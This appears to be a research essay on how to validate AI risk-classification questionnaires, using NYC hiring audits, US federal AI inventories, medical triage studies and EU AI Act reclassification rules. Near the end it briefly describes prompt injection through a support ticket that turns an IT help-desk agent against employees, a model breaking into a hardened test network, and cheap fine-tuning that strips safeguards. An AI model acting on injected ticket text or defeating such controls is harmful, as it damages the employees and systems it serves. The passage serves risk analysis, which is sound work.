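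The count was still low sixteen months after the law took effect. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) looked for every public audit up to early November 2024 and found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. They contrast this with an industry report's estimate that more than 98% of these companies use such tools. The gap overstates the number of missed tools, because some companies may not use them for jobs in New York and others may give them too little weight for the law to apply. But it is so wide that honest disagreement is unlikely to explain all of it.

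Employers also had a reason not to find out. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum penalty at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day. A published audit that revealed bias could lead to a much more expensive discrimination case. Nearly all the published audits reported that the less-selected group was chosen at least 80% as often as the most-selected one, which meets a common rule of thumb for avoiding suspicion of discrimination. Most of the tools may really have met that threshold, or employers with worse results may have kept their audits private.

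Enforcement did little to change the incentive. The city acts on complaints, but applicants rarely know which tools an employer uses or how much weight it gives them. A regulator's review helps only if the regulator can judge the cases better than the employer did. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state comptroller's audit of December 2025 called enforcement "ineffective", partly because the city's own compliance reviews were inaccurate.

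#### Risk levels in US federal inventories

US federal agencies publish more information about their decisions, including some of the exemptions they claim. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent register built from government data, lists 3,611 AI uses that 41 agencies reported for 2025. Agencies labelled 445 of them (12%) "high-impact", the label that requires testing, monitoring and a way to appeal. The share varies enormously:

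| Agency | AI uses reported | High-impact | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 367 | 215 | 59% |
| Justice | 314 | 114 | 36% |
| Homeland Security | 238 | 55 | 23% |
| Energy | 340 | 29 | 9% |
| Health and Human Services | 447 | 2 | 0.4% |
| NASA | 425 | 1 | 0.2% |

Some of this variation reflects differences in the agencies' work. Veterans Affairs runs hospitals, while NASA says that most of its systems are still in research. The Veterans Affairs figure also shows that an agency will sometimes accept extra duties. According to Government Executive (2026), the department's high-impact uses include a call-centre voice bot, which a less cautious agency might well have left out.

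The low figure at Health and Human Services is harder to explain. In FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'*, a policy analyst and a researcher question how a health department could have so few high-impact uses. The department had put four uses in the equivalent category the year before, and none of them kept the label.

One of the four dealt with reports about the safety of children released from government care. In 2024, the department said AI would help decide which reports to handle first. In a very similar entry for 2025, it said the tool extracts facts and checks whether forms are complete, and did not mention priorities. The department concluded that the tool was not "a principal basis" for decisions, so the high-impact duties did not apply. It may have removed the ranking function, or it may only have changed the description. The risk level depends on which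 it did, but outsiders cannot tell.

Agencies across the government decided that 110 uses on the presumed high-impact list were not high-impact. Many gave the same reason, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, called the "principal basis" test "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI rules, said it would be easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all. Her wording would probably produce more agreement, but it would also cover many trivial tools.

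Agencies also changed labels around the April 2026 deadline to meet the requirements for high-impact AI or stop using it. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Department of Energy removed the high-impact label from two Microsoft Copilot products at one laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency removed it from a records management system. The changes exempted these tools from the requirements. The new labels may well be right, since an office assistant or a filing system poses no obvious danger to anyone's rights, but the timing looks suspicious. An outsider would have to review the individual systems to tell whether the agencies were correcting mistaken labels or avoiding the requirements.

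As a rough estimate, agencies would have caught 445 of 555 high-impact uses, or 80%, if all 445 high-impact labels were right and all 110 exemptions were wrong. Some exemptions are surely justified, so the true figure for this group should be higher. But the estimate leaves out uses that agencies never presumed to be high-impact. For example, Health and Human Services plans to have AI do a first round of scoring on scholarship essays but did not list this use as presumed high-impact.

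It also leaves out systems missing from the inventories. GAO, the office that audits agencies for Congress, reviewed 20 agencies' inventories for 2022 and found that 15 contained incomplete or inaccurate data. Two inventories included software that turned out not to be AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the IRS, the tax service, had omitted several AI tools that contractors were supplying to help build criminal cases. The IRS began work in November 2022 on a system to identify employees who might be security threats, but didn't add it to the inventory until June 2025.

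Many omissions probably result from confusion and poor communication rather than concealment. According to ExecutiveGov, officials at the Small Business Administration believed from 2021 to 2023 that they had no AI uses to report, although the agency had publicly acknowledged using AI to detect fraud. New York City has a similar problem. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city relies on its departments to report their own AI tools and still has no complete list.

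These audits checked whether the inventories were complete and accurate, not whether each risk level was right. They show that some systems never reach the classification step. Even a perfect questionnaire would not classify the IRS's criminal-case tools if nobody filled it in for them.

### A range for clear and borderline systems

The table gives rough estimates of the share of truly high-risk systems that an honest, reasonably informed person would classify as high-risk using a quick questionnaire. The estimates are inferred from triage results, the small AI experiments and the evidence on self-classification, because no study has measured these shares on real AI products.

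| Kind of system | Inferred share put at the high level |
|---|---|
| Clear: purpose is settled and plainly on the list | 70 to 90% |
| Borderline: depends on an undefined term, an unsettled purpose or an exemption | 50 to 75% |

For clear systems, the low end of the range comes from the Delft experiment on the draft AI Act, where people classified 66 to 72% of the obvious cases correctly. Nurses using the ESI correctly identified 66 to 86% of the most serious cases, depending on the study and the definition. The top of the range is slightly above 86% because recognising a listed use should be easier than recognising a hidden illness.

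The range for borderline systems comes from how often people agree. Suppose that two people each choose the right one of two levels with probability *a*, whether the system is high-risk or not, and make their mistakes independently. If half the systems are high-risk, then

κ = (2*a* − 1)²

In the Delft experiment, agreement on the non-obvious cases was 0.23 without the decision tree and 0.09 with it. Treating these as kappas gives *a* = 74% and *a* = 65%, on a range that starts at 50%, the accuracy of a coin toss. The true accuracy could be lower, because people who share a misunderstanding agree more often than they would if their mistakes were independent. The calculation is rough because the Delft participants chose among four levels and rated very few cases, some of which may have had no single right answer.

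appliedAI could classify 60% of all the systems it studied. If the same share of high-risk systems is clear, the two ranges combine to between 62% and 84%. This is close to the range for triage, but it does not independently confirm the comparison, because the figures for clear systems are partly based on the triage results.

All of these figures assume an honest answer. If an honest person would catch a share *s* of high-risk systems, and providers choose the low level anyway for a share *d* of those, the questionnaire catches only

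*s* × (1 − *d*)

With *s* at 80% and *d* at 25%, the result is 60%. Nothing published so far gives a reliable value for *d*. The federal inventories suggest that organisations often use an exemption when one is available, and the New York figures are compatible with almost any value of *d*. When providers classify their own products, the inferred ranges are therefore better read as upper limits.

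Self-interest makes low-risk answers more doubtful than high-risk ones. A provider that calls its own product high-risk accepts costs it could have tried to avoid, so it has probably either judged the system correctly or been cautious. A regulator with time to check only some answers would learn more by checking the low-risk ones.

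## How to validate an AI risk questionnaire

The ranges for clear and borderline systems are informed guesses, which a regulator or a large company could replace with measurements from a study and an audit. In the study, people with nothing to gain would classify real systems, and researchers would compare their answers with an expert verdict. This would show how well the questions work when people answer honestly. To find out how well they work in practice, assessors would then audit the levels that providers gave their own products. The difference between the two results would give a first estimate of how often providers choose the low level for systems that an honest person would have flagged.

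### Users, decision and target

Before choosing systems to test, the researchers should write down who will use the questionnaire and what happens to a system at each risk level. The users matter because a start-up founder and a bank's compliance lawyer may answer the same questions differently. The consequences matter because underrating a risky system does more damage if a low rating ends all scrutiny than if it only lowers the system's priority for review.

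The researchers should also publish their cut-off and their target in advance, for example a sensitivity of at least 80%. Otherwise a regulator whose questionnaire catches 71% of the high-risk systems could decide afterwards that 70% was good enough. *STARD 2015*, a reporting standard for studies of medical tests, warns that a study without a stated hypothesis is open to generous interpretation and "spin" (Bossuyt, Reitsma et al., 2015).

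### Drawing real systems from a register

The systems used to test the questionnaire should be real, because scenarios written to illustrate a risk level tend to be clear-cut. In the EU, the public database can supply many of them once the high-risk duties start, including systems whose providers claim an exemption. The regulator would have to find unregistered systems in procurement records, app stores and trade directories. A company can use its own software inventory. In the US, researchers could start now with the 3,611 AI uses in the federal inventory.

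A study of breast biopsies is a good model for choosing the sample. In *Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology*, Oster, Carney and colleagues (2013) started with 19,498 biopsies from regional registries and drew cases at random within groups defined by the woman's age, her breast density and the original diagnosis. They included extra cases of two diagnoses that fall between harmless changes and invasive cancer, because these are less common and harder to classify, and disagreement about them affects treatment. The AI equivalents of these cases are systems with a claimed exemption, a disputed "safety component" or an unsettled purpose.

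When a hospital did not send its slides after three letters and two phone calls, Oster and colleagues moved on to the next case. Skipping uncooperative AI providers would be riskier, because they may have more to hide. A regulator that can demand documents is therefore better placed than a university to run the study.

### How many systems

To estimate a sensitivity *p* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, researchers need about

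n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

high-risk systems. For a sensitivity near 80% and a margin of 8 percentage points, this is 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0064, or 96. Only truly high-risk systems count towards the total, so at a 10% base rate a simple random sample would need about 960 systems. Halving the margin to 4 points would take four times as many.

Oversampling reduces the work. Suppose a regulator has a list of 10,000 systems and draws 450 of them:

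| Provider's position | Systems on the list | Truly high-risk | Drawn | High-risk among those drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered as high-risk | 800 | 720 | 90 | 81 |
| Claims the exemption | 400 | 200 | 60 | 30 |
| Neither | 8,800 | 88 | 300 | 3 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,008 | 450 | 114 |

The regulator would not know the third column in advance, but it could make a rough guess and adjust the numbers after a pilot.

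The researchers then have to weight the results so that each sampled system counts for the number it represents on the list. A system from the top row represents about nine others like it, and one from the "neither" row represents about 29. Without weights, 61% of the flags from a questionnaire with 82% sensitivity and 82% specificity would appear to be correct, because a quarter of the sample is high-risk. On the full list, only 34% would be correct.

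With weights, the margin for sensitivity is still about 8 points if the questionnaire works equally well in all three groups. The estimate is least certain for the "neither" group, where it depends on only three high-risk systems. If the study's users missed all three, the estimated sensitivity would fall by almost 9 points. Finding three in a sample of 300 is also compatible with between about 20 and 250 high-risk systems among the group's 8,800. A regulator mainly worried about systems nobody registered should sample many more from this group.

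Results by sector need larger samples too. The 114 high-risk systems would average about 14 for each of the eight areas of Annex III, with a margin of error of 21 points. Estimating each area to within 8 points would take 768 high-risk systems in total. A more realistic plan would be to choose two or three areas in advance and report results for the rest as rough indications.

### Who classifies the systems

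The regulator should recruit several people of each type that will use the questionnaire, such as product managers, engineers and in-house lawyers. It could divide the 450 systems into 18 sets of 25 and give each set to six people, two of each type. That takes 108 people and produces 2,700 classifications. All three types classify every system, so differences between them cannot arise because one type had easier cases. Participants should work alone, since colleagues who talk will agree more often than the questionnaire by itself would lead them to.

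Adding raters helps less than adding systems, because people who classify the same confusing product often make the same mistake. Suppose six people each classify 96 high-risk systems. If the correlation between their answers about the same system is 0.5, their 576 answers contain as much information as 165 independent ones. Compared with using one rater, this takes six times the work but only reduces the margin of error from 8 points to about 6.

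Each person should classify about five of the systems again a month or so later, without seeing their earlier answers. This measures intra-rater agreement, which *Reliability and validity of triage systems in paediatric emergency care* (van Veen and Moll, 2009) treats as part of a triage scale's reliability. Someone who gives a different answer the second time probably found the question unclear. If people repeat their own answers but disagree with each other, they probably interpret a term differently, which a definition or an official example could fix.

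The documents must stay the same between the two rounds. Canadian departments complete their Algorithmic Impact Assessment twice, at the start of design and again before launch, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, but the system has usually changed in between, so a different impact level the second time is not evidence of inconsistency.

Participants should work from the provider's own manuals and sales material rather than a one-page summary. For perhaps 50 of the systems, two participants could separately interview the product team and write their own descriptions before answering the questionnaire. This would show how much of the disagreement comes from gathering the facts, which a test with written cases cannot measure.

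People may also take more care when they know they are being tested. Oster and colleagues suggest that an ideal study might embed test cases in ordinary clinical work. A company could do something similar fairly easily by slipping a few systems with known answers into its compliance team's normal queue.

### The expert verdict

Three experts should then judge each system from the full file, including test results and answers from the developers. They should not know which level the provider or the study's participants chose. Van Veen and Moll warn that a triage study overestimates validity if the triage level and the reference standard are not assessed independently.

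In the biopsy study, three pathologists first judged each case separately. They recorded on a standard form whether the case was borderline, whether they would have wanted a second opinion, how difficult the diagnosis was, and how certain they were of it. Where they disagreed, they re-examined the slide together and discussed it until they agreed. AI experts could use almost the same form, with an added answer for questions the law does not settle.

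The researchers should publish how often the experts agreed before the discussion, because the final consensus doesn't show this. If pairs of experts initially agreed on only 80% of systems, a questionnaire that matches the final verdict 80% of the time may do about as well as another expert would. The same 80% match is poor if the experts initially agreed on 98% of systems.

### Publishing the full table

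The most useful result is a table that shows, for each reference level, how many systems participants assigned to each level. Readers can use it to calculate sensitivity and specificity at any cut-off and to apply their own weights to the disagreements. The report should still give unweighted and weighted agreement, with confidence intervals for every figure and separate results for each user type.

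The table needs a column for undecided answers. Suppose participants rate 70 of 100 high-risk systems as high risk and 10 as low risk, and answer "not enough information" for the other 20. Sensitivity is 87.5% if the researchers drop the undecided cases, 70% if they count them as low risk, and 90% if undecided systems go on to a full assessment. All three figures are correct, so the researchers must say in advance which one matches how the questionnaire will work.

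For Canada's questionnaire, the Secretariat tells departments to select the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, because the department earns fewer mitigation points. But it also lowers the score on the 65 questions about risk, so a department that knows little about its system will tend to get a lower impact level.

### Verification bias and random audits

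Verification bias arises when only the systems that a questionnaire flags get a full assessment. For example, a company might have 1,000 systems, 100 of them high-risk, and a questionnaire that flags 82 of the 100 and 162 others. If its assessors examine only the 244 flagged systems, they won't find the 18 high-risk systems that the questionnaire missed, so its sensitivity will appear to be 100% when it is 82%.

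Checking a few systems rated low-risk is not enough if researchers then pool the results. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives the example of a cancer scan on 500 people. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Counting only people who have a biopsy, the scan catches 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%.

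Of the 40 people checked after a normal scan, 5 had cancer, which implies about 50 cancers among all 400 people with normal scans. Of the 75 checked after an abnormal scan, 50 had cancer, which implies about 67 among all 100 with abnormal scans. The scan therefore caught about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%. This estimate assumes that the 40 people were typical of those with normal scans. If doctors had picked them because they looked ill, it would overstate the number of missed cancers. An auditor who checks only the suspicious systems among those rated low-risk creates the same problem, so the selection has to be random.

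Even a random audit gives an unstable estimate if it finds only a few misses. In the scan example, finding one cancer among the 40 instead of two would raise the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%. Cronin and Vickers also cite a cervical cancer study that reported 100% sensitivity after correction because it had found no misses, when a single miss would have lowered the result to 70%.

The company's 756 low-level systems include 18 misses. A random sample of 100 of them would contain between one and five misses about nine times out of ten. The estimated sensitivity would be 92% with one miss and 68% with five. About one such sample in thirteen would contain no misses. A sample of 400 would usually give an estimate between 77% and 88%.

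The company could learn more from the same effort by dividing the low-level systems into groups, such as claimed exemptions and everything else, and sampling the riskier groups more heavily. It would need to sample at random from every group and weight the results.

Systems rated low-risk must also get the same assessment as the flagged ones. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans in which 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal results had the definitive X-ray test, while the researchers used a different standard for the other 74. The paper warns that using a better standard for positive results than for negative ones makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high. A company that sends engineers to examine its flagged systems, but only rereads the paperwork for the rest, would make its questionnaire look more accurate than it is.

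An audit large enough to measure errors may still be too small to deter firms from giving false answers. If auditors check 100 of 756 systems, each system has a 13% chance of being selected. The small firm in the earlier example would save money by claiming the low level unless its chance of getting caught was above about 27%.

### What three medical checklists would require

Medical researchers have turned most of these precautions into checklists. Reviewers use QUADAS-2 to judge whether a finished accuracy study is biased. STARD lists 30 items that a report of such a study should include, and GRRAS (Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies) lists 15 for studies of agreement.

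| Checklist | Item | What it would require here |
|---|---|---|
| QUADAS-2 | Patient selection | A random sample of real systems, without removing the awkward ones |
| QUADAS-2 | Index test | Questions and cut-offs fixed before anyone sees the expert verdict |
| QUADAS-2 | Reference standard | A defined expert procedure, blind to the questionnaire's result |
| QUADAS-2 | Flow and timing | The same full assessment for every system, before the product or the law changes |
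| STARD | Intended use and role | Who answers, and what each level leads to |
| STARD | Indeterminate results | How the study counts "not enough information" |
| STARD | Funding | Whether the questionnaire's vendor paid for the study |
| GRRAS | Raters | How many, how recruited, and their training and experience |
| GRRAS | Independence | Whether raters could see or discuss each other's answers |

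These checklists can work for classification from paperwork as well as for laboratory tests. In *Accuracy of administrative data in ascertaining health conditions*, reviewers applied QUADAS-2 to studies of diagnostic codes in administrative health records. GRRAS does not require a description of the reference standard, and Oster and colleagues proposed adding that requirement, along with a description of the database the cases came from.

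QUADAS-3, published in February 2026, succeeds QUADAS-2. According to the University of Bristol, reviewers using it first describe an ideal trial and then judge each estimate in a study against it, instead of giving the whole study one verdict. This would suit AI questionnaires, since a study could give a sound estimate of how well they match the legal category but a badly biased one of how well they predict harm. *Quadas-3* (2026) also replaces the "flow and timing" domain with an "analysis" domain.

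A checklist helps only if researchers follow it. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* covers 74 studies of bedside ultrasound, which reported an average of 66% of the STARD items. Only five mentioned following STARD. The raters sometimes disagreed about whether an item was present (kappa = 0.54). A regulator would do better to require the full table and the raw answers than a signed statement of compliance.

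### Legal categories and interpretation

A lawyer might object that this misunderstands the task. Whether a CV-ranking tool "materially influences" a hiring decision is a legal question, which a court answers by interpreting the text. On this view, there is no hidden fact for a questionnaire to detect, and a study can only show how often one group of people agrees with three experts.

Agreement between raters can be measured without knowing the correct answer, so the objection does not apply to it. If six people put the same product at three different levels, companies with identical products will face different duties, whatever a court might later decide. Authorities can also interpret the same rules differently. EU data protection law requires an impact assessment for risky uses of personal data, and national authorities publish guidance on which uses qualify. *High Risk Categorisations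 in GDPR vs AI Act* compares the guidance from 30 European countries and finds gaps and differences in how it applies to AI.

Medical categories need interpretation too. Pathologists have to decide where abnormal cells end and early cancer begins. Oster and colleagues cite earlier work in which pathologists misclassified more than half the cases of one borderline condition. Researchers responded by measuring the disagreement rather than treating the categories as untestable.

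The objection is stronger for accuracy. A court can disagree with the expert panel, and its ruling would make some of the study's "correct" answers wrong. The researchers should therefore describe their results as agreement with an expert reading of the law on a given date, and exclude from the sensitivity figure any system for which the experts think the law is unsettled. A list of those systems would also help the Commission see which points its guidelines need to settle.

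### What regulators have done so far

No regulator or standards body appears to have run or required a study like this. The closest is a late 2024 pilot by Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, in which staff from 21 government agencies tried a draft impact assessment on 43 uses of AI. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Context, data and rationale*, the pilot looked at how participants completed the assessment rather than at what they answered. Participants rated only two uses high-risk, far too few to estimate sensitivity even if experts had checked them.

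The Digital Transformation Agency's *Findings and recommendations* reports on a survey with 23 responses. The questions were clear according to about 70% of the responses, but 43% listed the risk assessment as particularly challenging. Officials had to rate each risk after allowing for safeguards, which the agency thinks made subjective or inconsistent ratings more likely. It plans to make the criteria more objective and to focus on risk before safeguards.

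The agency also acknowledges that officials unfamiliar with AI may have rated some riskier uses as low risk. A low rating could end the assessment after three of its eleven sections, so the pilot had no reliable way to find such mistakes. The agency has measured disagreement between assessors before. iTnews' *DTA trials AI to assist Digital Marketplace application reviews* reports that two human assessors differed by an average of 0.92 points on a five-point scale when the agency tested AI for reviewing applications to a government marketplace.

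In Europe, European Parliament Research reports that the one harmonised standard published for high-risk systems by October 2026 deals with providers' quality management.

Canada comes closest to requiring a check of individual levels. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025), outside experts must compare a department's answers with the evidence and confirm the impact level before reviewing anything else. *Complete the review checklist*, a page on the government wiki GCcollab, prompts them to note any discrepancy that points to a different level.

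However, the department chooses the reviewers, who see its answers, and a Level II or III project needs only one reviewer. Review is also required only for Levels II to IV, so a project that a department wrongly places at Level I never reaches a reviewer. The published reviews can therefore reveal projects that were wrongly placed above Level I, but not those that were wrongly placed at Level I. The Secretariat could fix this by sending a random sample of Level I projects to the same kind of reviewers without telling them the level.

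## Reclassifying systems and recalibrating the instrument

A validation study describes a questionnaire on one date. Afterwards, companies update their products, legislators amend the law, and customers find new uses for old systems. There are four ways to correct the levels:

- **Reassessing one case** changes the level of a single patient or AI system and leaves the instrument alone.
- **Moving a cut-off** keeps the questions but changes which answers lead to which level.
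- **Rewriting questions** changes what raters look for.
- **Replacing the instrument** means sorting cases by a different method altogether.

Emergency departments have tried all four.

### Repeat triage of waiting patients

A patient's condition can worsen in the waiting room. The Emergency Nurses Association allows a nurse to amend the ESI level until a doctor or other provider evaluates the patient. The nurse must record what changed, why the level changed and what the nurse did about it.

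How often triage levels change depends partly on which patients are reassessed. *Design and Feasibility Assessment of a Compact Emergency Unit* reports that staff at two South Korean hospitals in 2025 could repeat triage if a patient's condition changed, and did so in 5.9% of visits. In *Factors related to changes in severity among adult and older adult patients*, all 421 patients at an internal medicine clinic received two ESI ratings. The second was more urgent for 27% of them and less urgent for 11%. No patients were rated level 2 the first time, but 26 were the second time. Results from a clinic may not apply to emergency departments, and some of these changes may reflect inconsistent rating rather than real deterioration. Still, a department that repeats triage only when somebody notices a change will probably miss some patients who need a more urgent level.

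*Evaluation of Nurse‐Led Triage in the Emergency Department* found that, across 493,211 visits to Spanish hospitals, staff re-evaluated patients at the more urgent levels more often. That is sensible care, but undertriaged patients are at the less urgent levels. A regulator that reassesses only high-risk AI systems would similarly miss those whose risk was underrated, so random audits should include systems classified as low-risk.

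### Five versions of the Emergency Severity Index

The ESI's developers revised it quickly at first and then slowly. The history up to 2005 comes from *Emergency Severity Index, Version 4*, a handbook by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ).

| Version | Year | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1999 | First use, at two university hospitals |
| 2 | 2000 | Criteria for children; updated vital signs |
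| 3 | 2001 | Refinements based on reports from users and research |
| 4 | 2005 | Wider criteria for level 1; new fever rules for children |
| 5 | 2023 | Two questions dropped; more emphasis on abnormal vital signs |

Version 4 has the clearest evidence behind it. Clinicians had noticed that level 2 included both patients who needed treatment immediately and patients who could wait at least ten minutes. In *Refining Emergency Severity Index Triage Criteria* (2005), Tanabe, Travers and colleagues followed 589 level 2 patients and found that 117 of them, about a fifth, received an immediate lifesaving intervention. The best predictor was the triage nurse's judgement that the patient needed one. Many nurses had apparently recognised the danger, but the criteria for level 1 were too narrow to include these patients.

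Agreement also rose with each early version. AHRQ reports a kappa of 0.68 for version 1, 0.69 to 0.87 for version 2 on actual patients, and 0.89 for version 3. The studies took place in different hospitals with different nurses, so the revisions may not have caused the rise.

Version 5 removed the two questions that had led nurses to choose levels by the number of free beds. The Emergency Nurses Association also replaced training cases that had reinforced biased decisions. It keeps a public log of even tiny corrections. Its *List of updates to ESI Handbook* (2025) records that in May 2023 it deleted a stray "less than" sign beside the age band "1–12 months" in the vital signs table.

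### Ranking cases and matching levels to harm

Choosing between a new cut-off and new questions requires separating discrimination from calibration. **Discrimination** is how well an instrument assigns higher levels to dangerous cases than to safe ones. **Calibration** is how closely the actual rate of harm at each level matches the rate people expect.

An instrument can lose its calibration while still ranking cases well. Suppose that a questionnaire sorts 1,000 AI systems into three levels, and that by the third year every system has become twice as likely to hurt someone:

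| Level | Systems | Caused harm in year 1 | Caused harm in year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 800 | 8 (1%) | 16 (2%) |
| Medium | 150 | 6 (4%) | 12 (8%) |
| High | 50 | 10 (20%) | 20 (40%) |

The c-statistic, a common measure of discrimination, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful system has a higher level than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.76 in year 1 and 0.77 in year 3. Sensitivity, the share of harmful systems at the high level, is 42% in both years. Researchers who measured only discrimination or sensitivity would conclude that nothing had changed, although a "low-risk" system is twice as dangerous in year 3 as in year 1.

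If the questionnaire produces a score, the regulator can lower the cut-off so that the highest-scoring low-level systems move up. If it produces only a yes or no, nobody can tell which of the 800 systems are riskier, so the regulator has to add a question or require more safeguards at the low level.

Tests of AI models often measure only ranking. Healthcare Dive describes a study in which a language model read pairs of patient histories and picked the more urgent patient 89% of the time. A model could rank patients this well and still place every patient one urgency level too low.

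### New fever rules in the Manchester scale

Dutch researchers changed the Manchester scale for children and measured the effect. A nurse using this scale chooses a flowchart for the patient's complaint and works down a list of signs until one applies. In the original version, the sign "hot child" made a patient "very urgent", to be seen within ten minutes. By a separate standard for urgency, that level was too high for 86% of feverish children older than three months. The researchers moved this group down to "urgent", except on flowcharts for problems such as fits. They moved wheezing children up, because 53% of them belonged at a higher level.

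van Veen, Steyerberg and colleagues (2012), in *The Manchester triage system*, tested such changes in live use, with nurses applying them to 11,481 children at two hospitals. Specificity rose from 79% to 87%, while sensitivity stayed at about 63%. The new rules therefore removed false alarms at almost no cost, but did nothing for the third of urgent children whom the scale missed.

Seiger, van Veen and colleagues (2014) later tested the changes in *Improving the Manchester Triage System for Pediatric Emergency Care*, using the records of 60,735 children in three countries and taking hospital admission as the standard. Their counts imply that specificity rose from 86% to 91% but sensitivity fell from 44% to 38%. The new rules moved 3,061 children out of the "very urgent" level, and hospitals admitted 402 of them. The changes therefore avoided between six and seven false alarms for each extra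 miss, which is a bad trade-off for anyone who thinks a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. But admission is a rough guide to urgency, and these children were admitted less often (13%) than those already at the "urgent" level (17%), so the lower level suited them.

For feverish children, the changes also corrected the ranking. Under the original rules, hospitals admitted 20% of the "very urgent" feverish children and 23% of the "urgent" ones, which is the wrong way round. Under the new rules, the figures were 37% and 16%. Among all children, the c-statistic stayed at 0.74, so an overall figure would not have shown the error or its correction.

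A plausible improvement can also fail. *Undertriage in the Manchester triage system* (Seiger, van Veen and colleagues, 2011) recommended checking every child's vital signs to reduce undertriage. In 2014 the same group tested a rule that made any child with an abnormal heart rate "very urgent". The rule would have moved 7,298 children to a higher urgency level, but hospitals had admitted only 11% of them, the same as for children in general, and the c-statistic fell to 0.71. The test was imperfect, because nurses had measured heart rate in only about half of the children and the researchers estimated the rest, but using old records let them find the problem without trying the rule on patients.

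### Machine-learning triage

Some hospitals now use software that predicts each patient's risk from past records and converts the prediction into a level. *Machine-Learning-Based Electronic Triage More Accurately Differentiates Patients With Respect to Clinical Outcomes* (2018) tested such a model on 172,726 past visits. Nurses had put more than 65% of the patients at ESI level 3. The researchers made the model assign the same number of patients to each level as the nurses had, so it could not look better by rating more patients as urgent. The model moved 14,326 patients from level 3 to a more urgent level. Of these, 6.2% needed critical care or an emergency procedure, compared with 1.7% at level 3.

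Results from actual use are harder to interpret. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (2026) analyses three US emergency departments for 180 days before and after they introduced a tool of this kind. The software recommends a level and explains why, but the nurse decides. The share of patients at levels 4 and 5 rose from 24% to 35%, while the share at level 3 fell from 49% to 40%. The median visit became 19 minutes shorter, and the researchers attribute about 16 of those minutes to the software.

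The departments clearly moved many patients to less urgent levels. The analysis covers money and speed, so it does not show whether the extra level 4 and 5 patients were as safe as those previously assigned to these levels. This calibration question matters more than the time saved. Several of the researchers, including the lead contact, work for companies in the Danaher group.

An Istanbul hospital tested a commercial AI tool against the ESI and the Manchester scale, with 6,000 adults in each group. Boğa (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management*, reports complications in 4.4% of the AI group and 10.3% of the Manchester group, and much lower odds of death in the department for the AI group. These differences look too large for triage alone to explain, especially as the study excluded patients who were unstable or needed immediate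 lifesaving treatment. The study lasted 23 days at one hospital, and Boğa says it could not firmly establish cause. *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, a systematic review, describes the effect of AI triage on real patients as poorly understood.

A Danish trial had a better design for deciding whether to replace an instrument. Hasselbalch, Pries-Heje and colleagues, in *Meeting abstracts from the 7th Danish Emergency Medicine Conference* (2016), describe a trial that randomly assigned two hospitals to start with either a new triage scale or the standard one, then switched them halfway through, so that each hospital served as its own comparison. The trial aimed to show that the new scale, which was quicker, was no worse than the standard one. Regulators could compare two AI questionnaires across government departments in the same way.

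### When a provider must classify a system again

The AI Act ties reclassification to events rather than dates. Under Article 25, a company that changes the purpose of a product so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. For example, an employer would take on these duties if it bought an assistant for answering questions about company policy and then used it to rank staff for promotion. Under Article 43, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that was not planned for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose.

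These rules leave a gap for products that a provider has already judged not to be high-risk. If the provider replaces the underlying model but keeps the stated purpose, nothing in the Act clearly requires it to repeat the assessment. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is stricter because it requires departments to update their impact assessments on a schedule and when a system's functions or scope change.

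The provider of a general-purpose model must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the compute threshold. The Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat a company that modifies another company's model as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Further training that removes a model's safeguards can take far less compute.

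A system's legal risk level can also change because the law changes, even if the product stays the same. The July 2026 amendment added two prohibited practices, which concern non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. Both bans have applied since 2 December 2026, according to the information site euaiact.com.

### The same answers, a different risk

Suppose a company classifies its IT help-desk assistant in January. The assistant answers employees' questions, its use is not on the Annex III list, and staff make any fixes themselves. In June the vendor switches to a stronger model, and the company lets the assistant reset passwords and install software. Its stated purpose is still to help employees with IT problems, so the questionnaire answers about its purpose and area of use do not change. But malicious text in a support ticket could now cause the assistant to lock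 out employees or install something harmful.

The legal level may still be correct, since the use remains off the list. But the questionnaire misses the change in risk because it covers the system's purpose, and the danger now comes from what the system can do. Risk can also change without a new model. In the AI Security Institute's tests, GPT-6 Astra typically needed more than 40 hours to break into the hardened network, so a customer who extends an agent's time limit from a day to a week may give it a new ability without changing the training computation.

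A questionnaire could detect such changes by asking about facts that play the role of vital signs in triage:

- which model version the system runs on;
- which tools and accounts it can use;
- which actions it can take without approval;
- how long it can work between human checks.

Companies can read most of these from the system's settings instead of relying on an employee's memory. Software could then prompt a new classification whenever one changes.

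### Amending the EU's list and compute threshold

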